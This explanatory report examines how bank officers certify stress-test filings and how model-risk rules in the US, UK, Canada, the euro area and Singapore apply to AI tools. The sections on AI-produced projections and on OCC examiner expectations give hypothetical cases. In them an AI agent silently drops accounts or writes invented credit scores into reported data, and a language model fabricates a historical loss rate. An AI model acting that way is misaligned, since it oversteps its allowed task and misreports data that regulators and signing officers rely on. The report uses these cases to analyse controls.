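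The attestation requirement still appears to exist. The estimate of eight firms accompanied revisions that took effect in March 2026, and the Federal Reserve Board's May 2026 notice renewing the forms is mostly about loan, card and counterparty data. The exact wording is less certain because the clauses described here date from 2016. The Federal Reserve's *FR Y-14A/Q/M Annual Submission (data as of December 31) Attestation Cover Page*, a draft from 2018, addresses only bank holding companies, although some savings and loan holding companies now file too.

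The form has changed often. The Federal Reserve's *FR Y-14A* page lists the current version and ten superseded ones dated after December 2017. In June 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Information Collections Currently under Review* listed further proposals for the FR Y-14. An officer who signs in 2027 should work from the cover page in that year's form, because replacing a few words, say "followed the instructions" with "fairly presents", would change what the officer certifies about the projections.

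### Certifying a company's accounts

The Federal Reserve compared its attestation to the rules on financial reporting in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act covers companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including the large listed US banks. Two of its sections require senior officers to certify those reports.

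Section 302 requires the CEO and CFO to certify every annual and quarterly report. Each states that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact. They also certify that the financial statements and other financial information fairly present the company's condition and results in all material respects. They are responsible for the company's internal controls, and must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by people with a significant role in them.

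Section 906 requires the same two officers to state that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's condition and results. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't comply faces up to ten years in prison and a $1m fine, or up to 20 years and $5m if they do so willfully. The SEC can also bring civil cases over false section 302 certifications.

Unlike the FR Y-14 attestation, these certifications require the chief executive's signature as well as the CFO's, and they cover public accounts that an outside auditor examines. For a large listed company, the auditor also gives an opinion on the controls. For the FR Y-14, a check of the controls by the bank's own internal audit or compliance staff is enough.

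The Act does not cover the FR Y-14A, because the bank sends that form to the Federal Reserve in confidence and does not include it in its SEC filings. If the bank discussed its stress-test results in its annual report, the officers' certification would cover that discussion. Investors would usually find it hard to sue over an honest projection there, since US securities law protects many forward-looking statements that come with proper warnings. That protection does not apply to forecasts in the financial statements.

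### Forecasts inside the accounts

The most important forecast in a bank's accounts is the allowance for credit losses, the amount it sets aside for loans it expects customers not to repay. US banks used to wait until a loss was probable before recording it. Under the current expected credit losses (CECL) standard, which large listed companies began to apply in 2020, banks estimate the losses over a loan's whole remaining life as soon as they make the loan. The estimate must draw on past experience, current conditions and "reasonable and supportable" forecasts.

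International accounting rules, which banks in Europe, the UK and Canada generally use, are similar, but they require banks to record expected lifetime losses only for loans whose risk has risen significantly or that have already gone bad. For other loans, banks record twelve months' expected losses.

Many banks run several economic scenarios and weight them by how likely they seem. Suppose the invented bank gives 75% weight to a mild scenario, in which 4% of its $10bn card exposure defaults, and 25% to the severe one, in which 10% does. It loses 80% of what defaulting customers owe, so the losses are $0.32bn and $0.8bn, and the allowance is

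0.75 × 0.32 + 0.25 × 0.80 = $0.44bn.

If managers raise the weight on the severe scenario to 35%, the allowance becomes $0.488bn and pre-tax profit falls by $48m. No one can determine the right weight from the loan files. Yet the chief executive and the CFO certify the accounts that report the resulting allowance and profit to investors.

The two officers aren't guaranteeing that $0.44bn of loans will go bad. In *Fait v. Regions Financial* (2011), a case about a bank's share offering, a US federal appeals court treated a judgement about whether loan-loss reserves were adequate as an opinion. Investors who sued had to claim that the bank's managers didn't believe it, and these investors had not. In *Omnicare* (2015), also about a share offering, the Supreme Court added that a sincere opinion can still mislead if it leaves out important facts about what the speaker did, or failed to do, to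 reach it.

Neither case was about a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, but both help to show that an officer can honestly claim to hold an opinion about a forecast and to have a proper basis for it. A bank that described its allowance as the product of careful review, when its staff had only accepted a model's output, would be in trouble for lacking that basis, even if everyone sincerely believed the figure.

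The same model can also produce both certified and uncertified numbers. The allowance on 31 December is part of the bank's accounts, and on the FR Y-14 it counts as actual data because it is the amount the bank had set aside on that date. The allowance the bank projects for the ninth quarter of the severe scenario is projected data. If a faulty machine-learning model produced both, the CFO has certified the first number as fairly presented and materially correct, but has attested only to good-faith efforts on the second.

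US banks also file a detailed quarterly set of accounts, the Call Report, with their federal regulators. The CFO attests that the report follows the instructions and is true and correct to the best of the officer's knowledge and belief. Two directors must also attest that it is correct, or three at national banks and state banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System. This report includes the allowance too, so the CFO and directors are attesting to the correctness of a figure that is partly a forecast.

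The Federal Reserve's *General Instructions* (2019) for the FR Y-9C, the equivalent accounts for a whole holding company, require the CFO's signature and cite the same two criminal statutes as the FR Y-14. The company keeps that signature on file for three years and does not send it to the Federal Reserve with the electronic filing. So a holding company with no duty to attest to its FR Y-14 can still have a CFO who signs for its regulatory accounts, including the allowance.

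### Certifications in other countries and in insurance

Outside the US stress test, regulators differ on who signs and how much the signature covers. The table's last column gives the main consequence of a false statement or breach of duty.

| Regime | Who answers | What the statement or duty covers | Are projections covered? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US FR Y-14 | CFO, at eight banks | Correct actual data and effective controls; efforts to follow instructions | Only the efforts to follow instructions | Criminal statutes on false statements |
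| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Chief executive and CFO of companies that report to the SEC | Accounts fairly presented; controls | Yes, if they are in the certified report | SEC action; up to 20 years in prison |
| US Call Report | CFO and two or three directors | True and correct accounts that follow the instructions | Credit-loss allowances | Civil fines; criminal statutes |
| UK senior managers regime | The senior manager to whom the firm gives the responsibility | Managing internal stress tests; accurate and timely stress-test information | Yes, as part of the stress test | Fine, restriction or ban |
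| Euro-area capital adequacy statement | Management body; the bank decides who signs | Whether capital is adequate, and the reasons | Yes | No special penalty; supervisor can demand more capital or better processes |
| EU public risk disclosures | At least one member of the management body or senior management | Disclosures made under the bank's formal policies and controls | Mostly not | Administrative penalties |
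| Canadian capital returns | Senior management, with separate opinions from internal and external auditors | Capital, leverage and liquidity returns that follow the rules | No, apart from estimates in the accounts | Supervisor's general powers |
| US own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA) | CRO or other executive in charge of risk management | The insurer applies the process it describes, and its board received the report | Projections are in the report, but the signature does not vouch for them | Set by state insurance law |

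The UK has no close equivalent of the FR Y-14 cover page. Its rules assign duties to individuals rather than relying on a signature for each report. A larger bank must give one senior manager responsibility for its internal stress tests and for the accuracy and timeliness of the stress-test information it sends to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulators can act against the manager, but they must show that the manager failed to take steps that someone in the job could reasonably have taken. Larger UK banks must also name a senior manager for model risk.

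The European Central Bank comes closest to asking for a statement about the forecast. In its guide to banks' own capital assessments, it expects the management body to give its view of whether the bank's capital is adequate and explain its main arguments. The assessment covers at least the next three years and includes adverse scenarios. Directors who sign such a statement can't say they only followed instructions, because the conclusion is theirs. But this is a supervisor's expectation with no criminal penalty of its own, and "adequate" leaves a lot of room for judgement.

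The statement on EU public disclosures is weaker for this purpose. EU law requires a member of the management body or senior management to attest in writing that the bank made its disclosures according to its own formal policies, internal processes, systems and controls. If those policies are poor, the disclosures can be of little use even when the attestation is true.

American insurers make a similar certification, but their report includes a forecast. In the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), an insurer assesses its own risks and whether it would stay solvent under stress. Larger insurers and insurance groups send a summary to their state regulator each year. The executive who signs the summary attests that the insurer applies the risk-management process it describes and that the board or one of its committees has a copy. The signer is usually the chief risk officer, whom the Federal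 Reserve rejected as a signatory. Both regulators may have chosen sensibly, since the ORSA statement is mainly about a risk process rather than controls over data.

A US life insurer's appointed actuary does vouch for a forecast. Each year, the actuary must give an opinion on whether the insurer's reserves, considered together with the assets behind them, adequately provide for its obligations to policyholders. These obligations may run for decades, and the actuary often has to project them under several interest-rate paths. The work must follow published professional standards, and the actuary can be disciplined for doing it poorly even if the forecast turns out right. A regulator can therefore require someone to vouch for more than the accuracy of the data without requiring them to guarantee the outcome. This works partly because the actuary has been trained to judge the method, which a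 bank's CFO may not have been.

### If AI produced the projection

None of these certifications has a general exception for AI-generated numbers, and an officer cannot delegate the signature to a software supplier. But a mistake by an AI agent can make one certified statement false without affecting the truth of another.

In the earlier card example, the agent dropped the accounts without credit scores before it ran the loss model, so the projected loss came out $40m too low. The agent changed only its own working copy, so the bank's monthly card data are still right. The FR Y-14 clause on material correctness is therefore true, and this error does not make the clause on controls over actual data false. The bank did not fully follow the instructions, because it left out part of a portfolio that the form covers. But the CFO attests to good-faith, reasonable efforts, and can defend that statement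 if the bank had a sensible way of checking the agent's work.

Now suppose the agent fills the gaps with an average credit score and writes it into the file that becomes the FR Y-14M. The bank has then reported invented scores for those accounts as actual data. This calls the correctness clause into question, and also the controls clause if the bank's procedures would not have caught the change. The Federal Reserve could also use the false scores in its own models. So the AI tools that clean and move the data may create the most risk for the signing officer, though a bank is likely to give far more attention to the loss model.

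A draft of the written explanation falls between the two. If a language model invents a 2009 loss rate to justify an overlay, the sentence is a claim about the past, but it is unclear whether the FR Y-14 clause on actual data covers the supporting text. The warning about knowing and willful misstatements applies to the whole report, so an officer who noticed the invented rate and signed anyway would be at much greater risk than one who missed it.

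The agent's $40m error would affect the accounts if the bank used the same calculation for its allowance. The officers certify that the accounts as a whole are fairly presented, so an error of that size might not be material at a very large bank. If it were material, the officers would need to show that they didn't know about it and that the bank had designed its controls properly. Saying that the model is too complex to explain would be a poor answer under CECL, which requires forecasts that the bank can support.

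A statement about process is true if the firm followed the process it has written down. An insurer might state in its ORSA that a person reviews every loss projection before the board sees it. If an agent now produces the projections and nobody reviews them, the attestation is false even if every number is good. An insurer that openly described an unreviewed AI process and then followed it could truthfully attest to a very bad process, so supervisors have to judge the process as well as read the attestation.

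A British senior manager would have to say whether they knew the bank used the agent, who tested it, and what happened when the tests found a problem. An honest belief that the figures were right would help less than it does under the American criminal statutes, because the regulator asks what a reasonable person in the job would have done. In the euro area, the management body would have to be able to defend its own conclusion about capital, including the parts that depend on the agent's projection. Directors who cannot explain why card losses come to $0.76bn are not well placed to state that the bank has enough capital to absorb them.

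## Which model-risk rules apply to AI models?

US guidance on model risk covers the machine-learning models in a stress test, but since April 2026 it has excluded generative AI and AI agents. British and Canadian supervisors use wider definitions, so the same tool can count as a model in London or Toronto but not in New York. The definition matters to the signing officer because it largely determines which tools an independent validator has examined before the officer receives the figures.

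### What the rules ask a bank to do

Model-risk rules call for much the same basic work everywhere. The US version is the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks.

A bank first needs an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, with enough detail for someone to understand the risk of each model and of all of them together. Errors that seem tolerable in each model can add up to a larger risk. For example, if the card and mortgage loss models both rely on the same faulty unemployment series, their errors may push the capital ratio in the same direction.

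The bank then ranks its models by materiality, which depends on how much business relies on the output and what the bank uses it for. The agencies generally treat models that help meet regulatory requirements as riskier than other models. The invented bank's card-loss model covers $10bn of exposure and feeds a regulatory report, so it would rank near the top. A model that predicts how much cash a branch needs on Fridays would rank near the bottom, and the bank might do little more than list it and occasionally check whether it had become more important. Complexity also adds to a model's risk, so a boosted model would normally get more scrutiny than an equally material three-variable regression.

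Developers should first state clearly what the model is for, and should test it on data not used to train it. For example, they might train it on card accounts up to 2018 and check how well it predicts defaults in later years. If the bank later puts the model to a new use, it should consider further analysis. This matters in stress testing, where a bank may be tempted to reuse a model that scores card applicants, even if the model was trained on little data from recessions.

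Validation normally comes before a model's first use. Validators examine the model's design and data, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. When theory gives little help in judging a complex model, the agencies suggest benchmarking it against other models or using interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributes to the result. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, but it should tell users about the limitations and consider tighter controls. For example, a bank may well want to use this exception if it finds a fault in its loss model in March and the filing is due on 5 April.

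Once the model is running, the bank monitors it, because customers, products and markets change. If performance gets worse, the bank may apply an overlay, adjust the model or rebuild it.

The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, even if the supplier keeps its code and data secret. The bank, or someone it hires, still has to understand the design and test whether the model works for the bank's purpose. The UK survey described earlier suggests that many firms would struggle to do this for AI models.

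All of this depends on effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. A validator who finds a serious flaw but can't persuade anyone to fix it provides little protection, and the officer who signs may never hear about it.

### The change of 17 April 2026

From 2011 to 2026, the main US guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote together and the FDIC adopted in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The OCC published the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and withdrew several older documents, including its examiners' booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

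The new definition of a model is narrower. It covers a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The 2011 definition did not require complexity, and it also included mathematical theories. The agencies now expressly exclude simple arithmetic, such as a sum in a spreadsheet, and rule-based software that is not based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

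In the hypothetical bank's test, the boosted card-loss model clearly counts as a model. The program that adds up the losses and divides capital by risk-weighted assets does not, but a mistake in it would also make the final ratio wrong, so the bank has to catch such mistakes through its ordinary software and reporting controls.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30bn in total assets. It can also apply to a smaller bank if its models are unusually numerous or complex. Banks that file the FR Y-14 are all above the threshold, since they have at least $100bn.

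The 2011 guidance called for banks to review each model at least once a year. Under the 2026 text, the timing depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and practical limits such as missing data. The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank organises its risk department. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a more principles-based approach.

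The new guidance lets banks spend their time on the models that matter, but a signing officer now learns less from hearing that a model "passed validation". Under the old guidance, the officer could assume that someone was supposed to have reviewed the model within the past year. Now the officer needs to ask when the validators did the work, what they tested and whether the model has changed since.

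### What happens to a bank that ignores it

The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says only that non-compliance "alone" will not do so, and a footnote in the joint text supports this version. The agencies can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

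An examiner therefore shouldn't criticise the invented bank just because its inventory is incomplete. The examiner could criticise the bank for an unsafe practice if the incomplete inventory let an untested model into the capital plan and the bank paid out money it turned out to need.

Stress tests also have their own binding rules. The regulation on company-run tests requires senior management to maintain a process for validating and updating the bank's stress-testing practices. That rule dates from 2014 and has no exception for generative AI. The supporting documents proposed for the FR Y-14 in 2015 included a model inventory and validation reports. A bank that treated SR 26-2 as optional could therefore still break the regulation or the reporting instructions.

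### The dispute over generative AI

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models, including large language models, from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers traditional statistical models and all other AI, including gradient boosting and neural networks that only estimate default rates.

The guidance does not define "generative", which leaves some awkward cases. If an AI agent writes the code for a boosted-tree model, the guidance covers the model but not the agent. A bank might also use a large language model to estimate each borrower's probability of default from loan officers' notes. That estimate is quantitative and can go into the same loss formula as the boosted-tree model's output, but it still seems to fall outside the guidance because a large language model produced it.

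The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the exclusion leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI for themselves, especially about agents. This criticism has some merit for stress testing. Language models and agents can invent a 2009 loss rate or drop 5% of the card accounts without flagging it, which a boosted model doesn't do, though it can be unstable. Yet the agencies have removed language models and agents from the one document that explains what validation should involve.

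However, the change may have removed less coverage than it seems to. SR 11-7 also defined a model by its quantitative output, so a tool that only drafted text was arguably outside the old guidance too. The loss of coverage is clearer for generative tools that produce numbers, such as one that reads loan notes or suggests the size of an overlay.

On the other reading, the exclusion returns these tools to the general duties that apply to everything a bank does. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks must still face up to the risks. The agencies' own footnote points the same way, because it tells banks to use their existing risk-management and governance practices to decide on controls for anything the guidance does not cover. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, makes a related case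 that examiners already have some tools for checking that these systems operate safely. (Patrick Harker is a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.)

Examiners seem to have followed this second reading, applying model-risk ideas to AI within weeks of the exclusion. In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* quoted one unnamed source as saying that AI came up in every bank examination. According to the article's sources, the agencies were assessing it under existing frameworks, including model risk management. The article doesn't show whether examiners applied model-risk ideas to generative tools.

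The second reading fits the text better, since the footnote states that a bank's own governance should cover what the guidance leaves out. But that reading doesn't resolve the critics' practical complaint. A general duty to manage risk requires the invented bank to control its agent without specifying how many test runs are enough or how independent the tester has to be, so two careful banks could reach very different answers.

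The guidance does cover part of an agent's work through the loss model, because validators examine the data that goes into a model. If an agent removes accounts before the loss model runs, it has changed data that validators should examine. But even a perfect validation of the loss model would not reveal what an agent did to the tables after the model ran.

### What US examiners now look for

In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap for the banks it supervises with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence under an executive order published that October, and doesn't imply a system smarter than people. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and says a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

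The OCC's framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, and it is even less binding than SR 26-2. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) points out that it mostly lists what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It is useful to a bank as a preview of an examiner's questions.

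The OCC's main idea is that controls should depend much more on the possible consequences of a failure than on how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Examiners can sort uses into four tiers, and Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for doing so: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, and where the system came from.

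Tier 4, the lowest, is for tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data, as Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains. Tier 1 is for systems with significant autonomy and a possible effect on customers or finances. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) lists real-time credit decisions in Tier 1, and AI-assisted underwriting and messages that agents send to customers in Tier 2. None of its examples is much like a stress-test filing, so a bank would have to work out the tier itself.

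The OCC suggests that some of the usual model-risk principles may be useful for generative AI, but that banks may need to adapt them. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) mentions models that a supplier updates continuously and tools whose output varies between runs.

Another suggestion, which would be particularly useful for agents, is that a bank may describe what a system is allowed to do in testable terms, and examiners may treat anything beyond that as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. The invented bank could specify that its agent may run queries and fix formatting errors, but must stop and ask a person before it leaves out or changes any record. Dropping the accounts without credit scores would then be a control failure as soon as it happened, even if nobody noticed the missing $40m of losses.

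According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, for human review to be effective, a reviewer may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject the system's output, and approving large volumes of output can undermine the review.

But the Federal Reserve, not the OCC, supervises the holding companies that file the FR Y-14, and the framework does not bind Federal Reserve examiners. In practice the two agencies' oversight overlaps, because a holding company often uses the same tools and staff as its national bank, and national banks with more than $250bn in assets must also run stress tests for the OCC. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, October 2026) reported, again from unnamed sources, that all three agencies, including the Federal Reserve, wanted to know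 what limits banks place on agents, who approves the agents' actions, and whether banks can trace the agents' decisions afterwards.

### The promised request for information

When the agencies excluded generative AI in April 2026, they promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. The request would not make rules, but it would let the agencies gather evidence on whether to keep the exclusion.

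There is no clear sign that they have issued the request. In June, CNA still described it as planned. In mid-November, Steptoe discussed the OCC framework alongside the April guidance and a September framework from the state bank supervisors, but did not mention a request. That omission is weak evidence, since a law firm's summary can leave things out.

Two other requests are easy to mistake for this one. In March 2021, the agencies asked banks about AI, including governance, risk management and whether banks needed clearer rules, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021). The FDIC has also issued a request that mentions agentic AI. That request covers how examiners check banks' IT systems, including how they can tell controlled experiments from unsafe adoption, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination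 program as AI threats grow*.

### Rules outside the United States

Most other large financial centres have chosen not to separate generative AI from the rest.

| Text | Date | Who it covers | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | In force since 17 April 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30bn in assets | Excluded |
| US: OCC framework | Issued 4 November 2026 | OCC examiners | Main subject |
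| UK: SS1/23 | In force since 17 May 2024 | Banks with permission to use their own models for capital requirements | Not excluded; wide definition of a model |
| Canada: Guideline E-23 | In force from 1 May 2027 | All federally regulated banks and insurers | Within the definition, which names AI and machine learning |
| Euro area: ECB guide to internal models | Revised July 2025 | Banks that use their own models for capital requirements | Not treated separately; has a part on machine learning |
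| Singapore: proposed AI risk guidelines | Consultation in November 2025 | All financial institutions | Included, along with AI agents |

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out five principles in SS1/23, covering identification and ranking of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit model risk. They replaced an earlier set written specifically for stress tests. Under the PRA's definition, a model's inputs and outputs can both be qualitative. This matters for language models because the US definition requires a quantitative estimate. The PRA also expects banks to document overlays and review them independently, in proportion to their size.

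Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its revised model-risk guideline, E-23, in September 2025. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods, as well as methods based on judgement. A model's risk rating determines how much validation and monitoring it needs. The revised guideline takes effect in May 2027 and will apply to insurers' stress tests from then on. Until then, the supervisor's 2017 guideline applies, which covers banks and other deposit-takers but not insurers.

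The European Central Bank's guide is narrower, applying only to the models that banks use, with the supervisor's permission, to calculate their capital requirements. The ECB expects machine-learning models to be explainable enough for their users and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. The guide does not cover models used only for a bank's own stress test, but many banks start their stress projections from the default estimates of their approved models. Those estimates would have met the ECB's standards, but the step that adjusts them for a recession might not have.

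The Monetary Authority of Singapore's proposal comes closest to a rulebook specifically for AI. It would have firms keep an inventory of their AI uses and rank each by impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Firms would have a year to adjust after the final version is issued. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, opened its own consultation in June 2026, but its recommendations don't bind a bank until a national authority adopts them.

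The EU's AI Act does not class stress testing as high-risk. Its high-risk list includes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, and AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance. According to the Act's introductory text, systems for calculating banks' and insurers' capital requirements should not count as high-risk. But if a bank uses the same model to approve personal loans and to project losses in the stress test, the lending use falls under the high-risk rules, and the bank can't easily meet those rules for only part of the model.

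### Three tools in one stress test

Suppose the invented bank uses three AI tools in its stress test. A boosted-tree model estimates card losses. A large language model proposes the $200m overlay for office loans and drafts the justification, and managers approve both. An agent collects the results and assembles the final tables. Suppose also that a British bank covered by SS1/23 and a Canadian bank use the same three tools.

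| Tool | US (SR 26-2) | UK (SS1/23) | Canada (E-23, from May 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted-tree loss model | Inventory and full validation | Inventory and full validation | Inventory and full validation |
| Language model that proposes the overlay | Outside the guidance; the bank's own governance applies | Probably a model; the overlay also needs its own review | Probably a model; depth of validation depends on risk rating |
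| Agent that assembles the tables | Outside the guidance; the bank's own governance applies | Probably a model, or close enough to need similar controls | Probably a model; depth of validation depends on risk rating |

The boosted-tree model is the easy case because it is complex, statistical and quantitative, it covers $10bn of lending, and a regulator receives the result. The US exclusion for generative AI doesn't apply, because the model isn't generative. SR 26-2 alone can't force the bank to validate the model, but the stress-test regulation requires a validation process, and a bank that left its main card-loss model out of that process would have trouble showing that it met the requirement.

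The second tool's $200m overlay adjusts the output of a loss model, so in all three countries the bank should be able to explain where the figure came from. In Britain, the PRA's expectations on overlays apply whether a person or a machine produced the figure. The language model itself is outside SR 26-2. An OCC examiner might still treat it as low-risk if it only drafted the argument for a number managers had already chosen. Once it proposes the number, it affects reported capital, and the OCC's framework suggests that a tool approved for internal research may need further review before it influences decisions.

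In the UK and Canada, the language model fits the definition of a model in either role because it turns inputs into outputs by statistical methods, and the PRA accepts text as an output. However, neither supervisor's text settles this exact case. Neither supervisor would expect the same amount of testing for both roles. A bank could reasonably check the drafting tool briefly and reserve full validation for the tool that suggests $200m.

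The agent is the hardest to classify. Ordinary software that assembled the tables would not be a model under SR 26-2, because it would follow fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. An agent is less predictable, but it is also outside the guidance, for a different reason. The American bank can therefore replace a reliable program with a less reliable one without any new validation under SR 26-2. The OCC's tiers would at least reflect the change. The agent handles the bank's financial data, so it doesn't fit Tier 4, and its tier should rise if nobody checks the tables before they go to the officer.

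A British bank would find it harder to leave the agent out. The PRA asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of their model-risk framework even to rule-based calculations that are complex and materially affect decisions. It would be inconsistent to apply those controls to a spreadsheet but not to the agent that replaced it. From May 2027, Canada's rules will cover AI methods that turn data into results, so a bank there would need a good reason to keep the agent's language model off its inventory.

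The bank can avoid much of this difficulty by having the agent write a program that assembles the tables, rather than assemble them itself for each filing. A person tests the program, and the bank then uses it for every filing. Because the code is fixed, it produces the same tables whenever it is run on the same data.

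## How does a model result reach the officer who signs?

Many people handle a projected loss before the chief financial officer sees it, and almost all of them pass on a shorter version than they received. Months of work by several teams may reach the officer as a slide deck, a stack of signed statements and a cover page. Some shortening is unavoidable because nobody could read everything behind a stress test. The officer has to trust that colleagues cut the right things and that the people who checked the work reached their conclusions independently. AI makes that independence much harder to assume.

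### From the developer to the board

No single rule prescribes the whole chain, and banks merge or rename some of the steps. The invented bank's version is fairly typical.

| Who | What they produce | What the next person gets | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Code, test results and a development document, often hundreds of pages long | All of it | Versions the developer tried and rejected |
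| Model owner | A request for approval, with the model's purpose and known limits | The request and the development document | Doubts that nobody wrote down |
| Validator | A validation report that ranks its findings by seriousness | A summary, a rating and the open findings | Tests that the model only just passed |
| Model-risk committee | Minutes that approve the model, often with conditions | The model's status: approved or not | The reasons for the conditions |
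| Aggregation team | Combined tables and a log of differences between totals | Losses and revenue by type and quarter | The range around each estimate; small fixes |
| Overlay committee | A memo and a log entry for each overlay | Adjusted totals and a list of the larger overlays | Amounts the committee considered and rejected |
| Sub-certifying managers | Signed statements, with any exceptions | A count of signatures and a list of exceptions | What each manager actually checked |
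| Internal audit | A report on the process | An overall rating and the main findings | Areas the auditors did not sample |
| Chief financial officer | The signed cover page and a presentation to directors | Results, main assumptions, main weaknesses | Nearly all the detail above |
| Board | Minutes and an approved capital plan | The plan, which goes to the Federal Reserve | Most of the directors' discussion |

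Suppose the developer of the card-loss model finds that two equally accurate versions give default rates of 10% and 12%, and reports this on page 140 of the development document. The validator repeats the test and records a moderate finding. The committee approves the model on condition that the owner monitors the range. But the aggregation team's template has only one cell for card losses, so the team enters a single figure, $0.8bn, and nobody after that sees the range. The CFO sees total losses of $4bn and a final CET1 ratio of 11%, and isn't told that the other version would have given 10.84%.

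Everyone in this case did their job. The bank could fix the problem by adding two cells to the template, one for the range and one for open validation findings.

Internal audit follows its own schedule, so its latest report may describe the process as it was before the bank began using an AI agent to assemble the tables. An officer who relies on a good audit rating should check which version of the process the audit covered.

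The separate capital plan rule adds to the directors' role under the stress-test rules. It requires the board or one of its committees to review how robust the bank's process is, see that the bank fixes any deficiencies, and approve the capital plan before it goes to the Federal Reserve. The plan contains the projections and is built on them, and the directors usually approve it after seeing less of the detail than anyone else in the chain.

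### What the Federal Reserve expects of the chain

The Federal Reserve described the chain it wanted in *Capital Planning at Large Bank Holding Companies*, an August 2013 paper comparing stronger and weaker practices at the banks it supervised. Two of the paper's seven principles, on internal controls and on governance, cover most of the steps above. Supervisors wanted independent review of models, documentation an outsider could follow, and audit coverage of the whole process. They also wanted directors to hear about weaknesses and uncertainties in the estimates as well as the results.

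In December 2015 the Federal Reserve put its expectations into two formal letters. SR 15-18 covered the largest and most complex firms, and the less demanding SR 15-19 covered other large firms. Since 2021, SR 15-18 has applied to Category I banks and SR 15-19 to Category II and III banks.

The 2013 paper was never a rule, and a bank today would work from the letters, which are probably still in force. The May 2026 notice on the FR Y-14 forms does not withdraw them. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability of the Board's stress testing framework* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), the memo in which Federal Reserve staff presented the 2025 stress-test proposals, does not withdraw them either. This is weak evidence, because neither document is about the letters, so a bank should check their current status before relying on them.

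The letters' guidance on model risk is dated because it relies on SR 11-7, which SR 26-2 has replaced. But their expectations about controls cover the whole capital planning process. If the letters are still in effect, they therefore apply to an AI agent that assembles the final tables, even though SR 26-2 does not.

### Sub-certification, and when an officer can rely on it

The CFO cannot personally check millions of card accounts, so lower-level managers sign for their own parts of the work. The head of card lending might state that the account file matches the ledger, that the monthly controls worked, and that the department has reported every error it knows of. The head of modelling might state that the final run used the version the validators approved. Banks widely adopted this practice after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, though the Act does not require it.

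These statements can cover more than the regulator asks for, especially on projections. The bank is free to ask the head of modelling to list every open validation finding, or the head of property lending to explain every overlay.

Company law gives some idea of when reliance is reasonable. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many US states follow, an officer may rely on employees whom they reasonably believe reliable and competent, unless the officer knows something that makes reliance unwarranted. This provision concerns the officer's duties to the company and is no defence to a false statement to a regulator. However, a dispute over good faith would probably depend on similar facts. British conduct rules require slightly more of a senior manager, who must take reasonable steps to delegate to an appropriate person and then to oversee the work effectively.

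Both tests are about relying on people. An officer can rely on a competent manager who checked an AI agent's output, but the agent is neither an employee nor an appropriate person. If the manager signed without checking the output, the officer is relying on the software alone.

The officer should ask questions if there are visible warning signs, such as a manager who took over the department three weeks ago, exceptions from last year that have disappeared without explanation, or forty clean statements that all arrive on the afternoon before the deadline. Even good managers can miss problems. If each of forty managers has an independent 2% chance of missing a material problem in their own area, there is a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) that at least one of them has missed something.

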